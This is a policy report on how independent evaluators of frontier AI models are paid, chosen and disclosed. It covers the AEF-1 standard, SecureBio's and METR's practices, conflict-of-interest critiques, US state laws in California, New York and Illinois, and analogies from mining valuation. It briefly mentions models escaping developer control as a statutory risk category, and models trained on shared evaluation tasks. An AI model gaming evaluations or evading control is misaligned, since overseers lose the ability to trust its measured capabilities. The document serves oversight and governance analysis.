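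In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had announced in December. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests used different problem sets. The released model also differed from the one in the announcement. The lower score is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it is a good reason to publish the model version, computing budget and problem set with any score.

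Epoch AI now commits to disclosing "research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Readers of the o3 announcement lacked both facts. The contract Epoch had signed would have prevented it from keeping this promise in 2024, so it will have to refuse any contract with the same confidentiality terms. Epoch also says that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. It discloses on its website that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so readers can at least see that it might gain from enthusiasm about AI.

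### What AEF-1 asks of outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent third-party assessments. Evaluators adopt it voluntarily. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, helped develop the standard, and staff at METR contributed to it, according to a progress report by METR (2025). The evaluators who wrote it therefore know the practical problems well, but they also had to write rules that their own organisations could meet.

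SecureBio has published its practices under the main headings of the AEF-1 standard, adding some rules of its own. Its account shows fairly concretely what an evaluator following the standard does.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Testing the first shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, and testing the second shows what a criminal could get after defeating the safeguards. SecureBio says which versions it received for each test. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.

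AEF-1 also bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest that bear on the work. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It states in every public report whether it received funding, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. If a developer's funding covers staff salaries, SecureBio still has some incentive to seek the next job. Disclosure in each report lets readers see which assessments involve that incentive, which a single statement about the organisation's overall funding would not show.

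Who controls the analysis is a separate question from who pays for it. SecureBio chooses its methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own reports. It publishes them alongside the developer's report so that readers don't have to rely only on the developer's summary. However, it does this only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", so SecureBio decides which results the public sees. Readers can more easily check whether a published SecureBio report is complete than whether SecureBio has published every report.

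The standard also covers methods and results. SecureBio lists the evaluations it ran, the settings and software it used, the results, and the period for which it had the model. If its resources fell short, it explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares how a model performs on the private and shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio also forbids developers to train on its evaluations and reports summary statistics instead of task-by-task scores so that developers can't tune a model to particular questions.

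SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, withholds test details that could help someone make a weapon, as well as protected intellectual property. It shows its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can point out confidential business information. But developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

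That last rule lets readers learn whether a secret matters without learning the secret, though they still have to trust SecureBio's answer. If SecureBio works under a clause like the one in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which makes publication depend on OpenAI's approval, SecureBio can follow its rule against concealing bad findings only as long as OpenAI limits its objections to accuracy and confidentiality.

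### Four days with Astra

SecureBio used the AEF-1 standard when it assessed OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI agreed to an evaluation period of five business days. According to NPR's report on the disclosure, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days, or six calendar days. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

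Testers can find much more in twenty days than in four. Suppose they have a one-in-ten chance each day of finding a particular weakness in a model. Their chance of finding it would be about 34% over four days and 88% over twenty. In practice, the daily chance isn't constant, and a set of prepared questions may take only hours to run. But capability testing also involves trying different instructions and tools to get the best performance from the model, and an evaluator with less time will try fewer of them.

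The short window doesn't appear unusual. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, another organisation that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, attributed this to developers' bargaining power. He said developers can almost dictate terms, and an evaluator has to decide which ones it will accept.

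An evaluator that accepts poor terms lets the developer cite an outside evaluator in its system card, but one that refuses may get no access and so have nothing to tell the public about the model. SecureBio accepted the terms and published them. This seems a reasonable compromise when the alternative is no test, but it works only if people read the evaluator's disclosure as well as the developer's summary. It also left OpenAI to decide how long the next assessment would last.

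### METR's unpaid work

METR says in one of its reports that it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products, and that it decides its own research methods. It adds that its work with unreleased models, together with the free computing power behind those products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided model access and tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models. METR uses this support for evaluations, research and engineering, so if a developer withdrew it after being criticised, the loss could disrupt work unrelated to that developer. A figure for the market value of the access and tokens would help readers compare them with a fee.

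METR also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies. Some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff". METR has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs a person's possible bias against the skills a project needs. The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on outside verification, estimates that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed.

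METR discloses the kinds of ties its staff have, but not their extent. "Some" staff could mean one junior analyst with a friend at the company or the project leader with a partner there. Naming the friend or partner would invade people's privacy for little benefit. METR could instead state the role of each staff member with a tie and whether they scored results or wrote conclusions.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. The argument has some force, since unpaid work limits the field to organisations with donors, who may have interests of their own. METR's policy avoids a direct commercial tie, while Apollo's makes it easier to hire staff and grow without philanthropy.

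### Conflicts that AEF-1 can miss

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes how AEF-1 treats personal and financial ties, comparing it with the rules of scientific journals and medical bodies. He notes that AEF-1 is around 19 pages long, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page. He argues that AEF-1 nevertheless ignores existing research on conflicts of interest and leaves gaps that the journals closed long ago.

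| Tie to an AI company | How AEF-1 treats it, according to Bak-Coleman | Case he gives |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's current job at the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist asks about it | None |
| A job that ended recently | The checklist doesn't ask | A researcher who left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI |
| Past consulting | The checklist doesn't ask | A former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o |
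| Talks about a future job | The checklist doesn't ask | A member of a METR team evaluating Anthropic was discussing a job there |
| A competitor's shares in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose them | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI later chose as an assessor |
| A competitor's control of the evaluator | The rule on control covers only the developer under assessment | None |
| A donor's investments in AI companies | The evaluator need not disclose them | An invented case in which one investor funds both a developer and its evaluator |

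The cases show that the ties exist, but not that any of them changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's argument doesn't depend on that. Readers of a medical paper expect to learn about an author's recent work for a drug company even if the paper is flawless.

AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which is wider than the questions on its checklist. When a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. METR did disclose the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's evidence for them. The researcher who had left OpenAI is a better example of the gap, because the checklist in the report in that case does not mention the earlier job.

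A general duty to disclose leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and an evaluator is poorly placed to judge its own bias. A specific question removes that decision. The journal PNAS, for example, treats an interest as relevant if it occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar question on the AEF-1 checklist would have covered recent jobs and consulting without requiring anyone to admit bias. Another could cover job offers and talks.

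A 48-month rule would probably apply to many people in so small a field, but the PNAS version calls for disclosure rather than exclusion. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology take a middle course in their medical guidelines, where experts with ties to a company whose product is under discussion, or to a competitor, can join the debate but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could do something similar by letting a recent OpenAI employee help build a test of an OpenAI model while someone else scores the doubtful answers.

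Competitors are a less familiar source of bias. A rival of the developer might hope for a harsh assessment, whereas the usual worry is leniency. Public announcements establish Anthropic's investment in Goodfire and the later assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic still holds its shares or has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the shareholding if it still exists. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI Evaluator Forum's open letter about evaluators who work inside developers, goes further. It asks that no frontier AI company own or govern the evaluator, and that the evaluator have no other significant business with such companies. That wording might still allow a minority shareholding with no say in how the evaluator is run.

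Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences evaluators. This problem has less to do with how AEF-1 is drafted. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to test the next model, as METR in effect did, but it can't guarantee that it will be invited to do so.

### Other reporting formats and developers' guidance

AEF-1 covers only third-party assessments, so it excludes the roughly two-thirds of cited evaluations that developers perform themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader format with six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the auditors' access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Most of the 24 evaluation reports examined in the paper lacked important items, including the auditors' backgrounds,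 conflicts of interest and type of access to the model.

The two formats overlap considerably on access and conflicts. AEF-1 is more useful for judging whether an outside evaluator was free to reach its own conclusion, because it covers control and who wrote up the findings. Audit Cards focuses more on review after the work is done. Its six headings don't require an outside evaluator, so a developer could fill in a card for its own team. A statement that the company's safety team had designed, run and reviewed a test would still be informative, even though the test would not be considered independent.

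STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological weapons evaluations to which METR staff contributed, lists what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, though rigorous evaluations aren't necessarily independent. Its drafters can ask for precise technical details because it covers only one family of risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's report, which is joint guidance from developers, gives three purposes for outside help: to confirm the developer's claims about capabilities and safeguards, to add independence of method, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. A virologist who helps a developer design a laboratory test needs expertise more than independence from the company, and a fee raises little concern if the developer describes the work as advice. Someone who confirms the claim that a model is safe to release needs both expertise and independence. If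 a developer thanks "external experts" in a system card without explaining their purpose, readers can mistake advice for confirmation of the developer's claims.

The Forum recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", and Kalkar and colleagues observe that these typically happen when companies opt in or commission and pay for them. Disclosure under these formats is also voluntary, so a developer can answer every question in Audit Cards for the assessments that reflect well on it and publish nothing about the others.

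The work of documentation may also explain part of the lack of disclosure. Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms duplicate work that evaluators already do for system cards, and that such documentation has not spread widely. Their tool therefore extracts most of its information from existing publications. This spares evaluators the paperwork, and it has worked well enough to show how many test settings are missing. However, it can't recover unpublished facts, such as a fee or a confidentiality clause. Reuel and colleagues also leave out most decisions that evaluators make before a test, because these seldom appear in published reports, and suggest recording them in preregistration systems.

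## What AI laws require

AEF-1 and similar reporting formats are voluntary, but in the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish information about their safety assessments. None of the three laws requires a developer to name the evaluators who tested its model or disclose who paid them. From 2028, Illinois will also require developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, including any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which it can do without testing a model.

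Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois audit as a change of approach. The law firm says the California and New York laws, like parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois adds an audit by an outside party.

### Who has to report, and on what

The first of these laws was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025). The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main reporting duties apply only to large frontier developers,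 meaning developers of such models whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year.

These companies must publish two documents. The frontier AI framework explains how the company generally assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties. The company must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. This report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information meets the transparency report requirement.

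The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, measures none of these dangers, so the act would probably not have required OpenAI to disclose that it funded the benchmark. The act also does not cover leaderboard scores or most of the test results that attract customers.

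New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and the same phrase about third-party evaluators. The legislature passed the original version in 2025, then replaced its main provisions with S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed that bill on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

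The table compares what these laws require with California's SB 813, a later law on the outside bodies that assess AI systems.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois transparency report | Illinois annual audit | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer say whether outsiders took part? | Yes, and to what extent | Yes, and to what extent | Yes, and to what extent, in machine-readable form | An outsider must perform the audit | No |
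| Must it name them? | No | No | No | Yes, the report lists the audit staff | No |
| Must it state who paid? | No | No | No | No, although the developer has to hire the auditor | No |
| Must anyone disclose ties? | No | No | No | Yes, the auditor discloses its staff's conflicts | The outside body reports relevant changes in its funding to the state |
| Must the developer publish unfavourable results? | A summary, for assessments made under its framework | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, subject to redaction | No |
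| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | Same as New York | No fine, but the outside body can lose its official status |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No separate date; the framework is due from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

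The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is less clear than the others. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the duty to report safety incidents. The clause on transparency reports gives no date. It refers to assessments made under a framework, and the act doesn't require a framework until 2028, so a developer could argue that it need not describe outside evaluators in Illinois before then. This makes little practical difference to a company that already publishes the same information in California.

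### What a developer can leave out

"The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" most naturally means how much outsiders did. A developer could describe this by writing that two outside organisations had each spent ten days testing a model for biological and cyber risks, without saying who they were, who chose them or who paid. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

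The law firm ZwillGen reads the duty even more narrowly, summarising SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose "whether third-party evaluators were involved", which a yes or no would answer. The statute's word "extent" seems to require more. A report that mentioned SecureBio's work on Astra but not that it lasted four business days would arguably leave out part of the extent. It is much harder to read "extent" as covering a fee or a shareholding, since neither describes how much work an evaluator did.

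None of the three laws defines "third-party evaluator". A developer could use the phrase for a government institute, a contractor that gets all its income from that developer, or perhaps even a company in which the developer holds shares. The acts define "affiliate", a company under common control with the developer, but use the term to calculate revenue and don't exclude affiliates from counting as third parties.

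The framework's section on third parties is also weaker than it first appears, because it only requires a developer to describe how it uses them, and the description can be modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". OpenAI's heavily qualified provision for outside evaluation would still count as a description of its approach.

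Large developers must comply with their own frameworks or face a penalty, so a stronger promise would be enforceable. A company that promised outside testing of every model and then skipped it would break the law, but a company that had promised nothing specific could skip it without breaking its framework. The rule makes existing promises more reliable but gives developers a reason to promise less. It probably works best for promises that a company would be embarrassed to withdraw, because the company must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

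Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The two laws do have the same requirement in their sentence on evaluators, but their framework requirements differ. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that use. New York's regulator could use this wording to challenge a vague description, but it doesn't mention names or payments.

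SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their reports, but expressly does not require it. Following AEF-1's rules on conflicts and payment is therefore optional. In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because not all developers were publishing enough. The act makes reporting mandatory, but each developer still decides what to write about its evaluators. Illinois improves on this slightly by requiring machine-readable summaries, which researchers could collect without reading every system card. However, an evaluator's name will still be missing if the developer doesn't enter it.

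### Unfavourable results

The three laws address selective reporting more than payment. A large developer must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, whether or not they are reassuring. If one of four assessments under its framework showed a serious danger, the developer could not lawfully leave that assessment out of its summary.

The developer writes the framework, so it can define which tests count as assessments. It could designate one official assessment and treat earlier runs as practice. A developer that ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring score might then claim to have reported the only assessment that counted. A framework that committed the developer in advance to reporting every run would prevent this, but none of the laws requires such a commitment.

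A summary also gives the developer more freedom than a full report would, because the developer can leave information out without redacting it or explaining why. When a developer redacts a document that it publishes under SB 53, it has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years. Permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. A contractual promise of confidentiality isn't on the list, so it can't justify a redaction on its own.

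The report is due before or when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to third parties. Lending the model to an evaluator doesn't count as deployment. If an outsider finds a problem a month after release, the developer doesn't have to update the report for that reason alone. The next report is due with the next new or substantially modified model, and each company's framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial.

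Developers do not have to publish transparency reports for models they keep for their own use. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but exempts these summaries from its public records law. New York and Illinois have similar arrangements for confidential reporting. Secrecy is easier to justify here because details of an unreleased system could help an attacker. But the public could learn that an assessment took place, and who performed it, without learning anything an attacker could use.

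### False statements, fines and detection

All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement doesn't break the rule if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

This rule could matter for claims of independence. If a company announced that independent experts had confirmed its safeguards when it had hired its own subsidiary, a court might well find the announcement misleading. The rule is less useful against omissions. A developer that accurately reports an evaluator's findings without mentioning the fee has made no claim about the fee. To show that the omission was misleading, the state's attorney general would have to prove that it gave readers a materially wrong impression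 about catastrophic risk or its management.

The rule covers overstating catastrophic risk as well as understating it, so a company that exaggerated such risks from its model for publicity could in principle break it. This is useful because developers sometimes benefit from looking dangerous. Exaggerated claims about coding or mathematical ability fall under other laws.

The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. California's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and the 3 million dollar maximum for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois is at most 0.6%. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A lawsuit over a misleading safety report could do more damage to a company's reputation than the fine does to its finances, but only if someone discovers the violation.

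Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act's main weakness is in discovering violations. The advocacy group says SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough."

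Whistleblowers could be a fairly good source on who commissions and performs assessments. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. A member of a safety team would know if a report had exaggerated outsiders' role in an assessment. The outside evaluator would know too, but the protection is for employees, and it isn't clear that it would help a contractor who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

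### The audit that California and New York dropped

California legislators considered amending SB 53 to require annual third-party audits of whether AI developers followed their own safety protocols, according to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

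New York's bill originally required large developers to hire auditors and report every year to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither New York's nor California's final law included the requirement. It also quotes California's AI policy working group, which had recommended third-party audits and called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". California's legislature adopted more of the group's advice on transparency than on independent assessment.

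The dropped audits would have filled only part of the gap in disclosure, because they would have checked whether a developer complied with its own protocols. A developer that had never promised to name its evaluators could have passed without naming them.

New York may also be able to require more disclosure without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives it power to make regulations. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The act's non-exhaustive examples are information after a safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. A rule that developers must name each evaluator and state who paid would fit the general wording, although a developer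 could argue that it went beyond what the legislature intended.

New York and Illinois both require large developers to disclose their owners to the state. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%. These lists might help an official notice that an investor in a developer also backs one of its evaluators. But neither state requires the developer to report who owns its evaluators, so the official would have to find that information elsewhere. Even then, a donor to a non-profit evaluator would not appear as an owner.

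### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois is the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect in 2028, two years before the one California dropped would have. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety.

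A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the two rules together as allowing no financial interest except payment for the service. That must be roughly right, since the first rule would otherwise effectively bar paid auditors.

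The ban on financial interests deals better with an auditor's ties to the developer it audits than with its ties to that developer's competitors. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI, because Goodfire and OpenAI would have no financial interest in each other. Goodfire's report on OpenAI would have to disclose conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work, but the act doesn't mention an interest that a rival developer holds in the auditing firm.

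Auditors can still hope for repeat work under the act, because developers need an audit every year, choose the auditor themselves, and may keep the same one indefinitely. An auditor that finds serious violations could lose its annual fee in later years, even though no payment depended on its findings. The act doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer, or require the auditor to publish that share.

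The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the auditor manages such conflicts. The report must describe the method and the kind of information the auditor examined, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

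These rules cover most of what a transparency report can leave out. Readers will know that the developer commissioned the audit, who performed it and what ties the auditor declared, but probably not the fee. As in AEF-1, much depends on what counts as a conflict, and the act doesn't define the term. An auditor could decide that a job at the developer two years ago was irrelevant and not disclose it.

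Readers also might not learn about every auditor a developer hired, because the duty to publish begins when the developer receives a report. If it dismissed a critical auditor halfway through and hired another, there might be no report from the first auditor to publish. Other professions require clients to explain why they changed auditor, but the Illinois act doesn't.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in redacted form. The developer can impose security measures, such as banning note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These measures protect real secrets, but they also make it harder for the auditor to check its reasoning later or prove what it saw, so a good auditor would describe them in its methods section.

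The developer redacts the published report and sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even when they ask for access, the act provides for it "with redactions". An official reading that copy can't easily judge whether the developer hid a weapon-related detail or an embarrassing conclusion. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, which at least preserves the evidence for a lawsuit.

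### Why a compliance audit is not a model assessment

Under the Illinois act, the auditor examines the developer's compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section covers the developer's framework, the transparency reports, the rules on redaction and the ban on misleading statements. It also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the audit covers the commitments in the framework. The duties to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The audit is therefore broader than Carahsoft describes, which is a check of compliance with the framework, and narrower than McDermott describes, which is a check of compliance with the Illinois law.

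An auditor can do all of this well without finding out whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards against biological misuse if a model correctly answers at least 80% of a set of virology questions. The model answers 74% correctly, and the developer reports the score, releases the model without the extra safeguards and passes its audit. An evaluator who watched novices use the same model in a laboratory might find that it helped them a great deal. The two results would not contradict each other, because the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed its own rule.

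A company can also break the law when its model is harmless, for example by taking 40 days instead of 30 to publish a change to its framework. A critical audit report is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model is unsafe.

The developer also writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. The state laws list topics that a framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but leave each company to choose its thresholds and tests. The auditor can recommend improvements to the company's policies and processes for complying with the law, but has no express power to reject a threshold as too high. A vague framework is easier to satisfy than a precise and demanding one, and leaves the auditor less to check.

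The law's access provision matters for the same reason. It gives the auditor "materials", which would include test records and internal documents, but doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to run its own tests on the model. An auditor might persuade the developer that confirming a reported score requires repeating the test, but it will often be able to establish compliance just by checking that the developer ran the test and copied the score correctly.

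A compliance audit can still expose several ways a commissioner shifts a result. With access to internal records, an auditor can compare the assessments a developer made under its framework with those in its transparency report. Turner and colleagues did something similar with antidepressant trials. An auditor can also check whether the outside evaluators existed, what they did, and whether the developer described their part fairly. If the law required developers to name evaluators and payers, the Illinois audit would already provide a way to verify those disclosures.

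A developer could truthfully advertise its model as "independently audited", but many customers would probably think that someone outside the company had found the model safe. The developer could avoid this confusion by saying that the auditor had reviewed its compliance with Illinois law. If it encouraged the misunderstanding, the ban on misleading statements might apply.

### California's voluntary scheme

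California has since passed a law that distinguishes the two kinds of work more clearly, though it doesn't require developers to commission either. CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), shows that it became law on 9 September 2026. The act defines an AI audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model. An IVO can therefore assess the model itself as well as the company's internal controls.

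CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. These assessments are only part of the scheme, and perhaps the less important part, because the act expressly does not require the organizations to carry out compliance audits. According to the same report, a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

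California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant is free of the assessed party's control and how the applicant manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The market-rate limit is a useful addition to the Illinois rule, since an unusually generous flat fee can also influence an assessor. The limit will be hard to apply at first because a field of a few dozen organisations has hardly any settled prices.

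Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report includes changes in the IVO's funding sources that are relevant to its independence. This gives the state general information about the IVO's finances, but someone reading a particular assessment needs to know who paid for it. If a developer had been an IVO's main customer since before the IVO was designated, that developer might not appear in the annual report, because the IVO's funding would not have changed.

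The companies that IVOs assess will also help shape the criteria, because the agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers have knowledge that the state lacks, and competitors may object to rules that favour one of them. But they have less reason to object to lenient rules that favour all of them.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, emphasised that the scheme was voluntary when announcing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July, noted that several California bills had proposed a duty to use independent auditors but none had yet become law. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 created such a duty.

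Under earlier versions of the bill, a developer sued over harm caused by a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence against liability. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final act, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. The weaker protection makes a certificate less valuable, so fewer developers may seek one, but it also gives them less reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible, according to PolicyRisk.

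### A proposal for mandatory assessment

The committee's analysis of SB 813 also describes a proposal from Anthropic that would go further than any of these state laws. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test the most compute-intensive models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. A framework that Anthropic published with the essay would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

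The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted copies of its latest risk report and system cards. It would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information. Because the evaluator would assess risk, it could object to a weak threshold that an Illinois auditor might have to accept.

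Readers would know who wrote the review because the evaluator would publish it itself. They would also know who commissioned it, since the law would require the developer to engage the evaluator. Anthropic's conditions rule out a financial interest in the developer and major conflicts of interest among the people doing the review. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, so an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would have the same reason to please the developer as an auditor in Illinois.

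## How other sectors require valuers to be named and their interests disclosed

Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would choose its own evaluator, just as owners in mining, oil and gas, donated property and mergers mostly choose their own valuers. Regulators in these four fields largely allow this, but they require some combination of a name, qualifications, a statement of ties and a signature, and they hold someone responsible for the figure. These rules make a bad valuation easier to trace and punish. There is less evidence that they prevent one, and investors kept claiming inflated deductions for donated land until Congress limited the deduction itself.

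### Bre-X and the qualified person

In the mid-1990s Bre-X Minerals, a small Canadian company, claimed to have found one of the world's largest gold deposits at Busang, in Indonesia. Someone was adding gold to the crushed rock before it reached the laboratory. An outside engineering firm used the laboratory's measurements of those samples to estimate how much gold was in the ground. In 1997 a larger company considering a partnership drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found hardly any gold, and Bre-X's shares soon became worthless. 911Metallurgist's *National Instruments NI 43-101 Technical Reports*, a guide on a trade site, traces Canada's mining disclosure rules to this fraud.

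Bre-X could have truthfully said that outsiders had tested the samples and made the estimate, but that disclosure would not have helped investors, because the company controlled the samples. The same problem arises when an AI evaluator works only from test records that the developer selected.

Canada's rules date from 2001, and their current text appears in the Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2024). A company with public investors may publish scientific or technical information about an important mineral property only if a "qualified person" prepared it, supervised its preparation or approved it. The qualified person must be an individual engineer or geoscientist who has at least five years of relevant experience, including some relevant to the project, and who is a member in good standing of a professional association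 that can suspend or expel its members.

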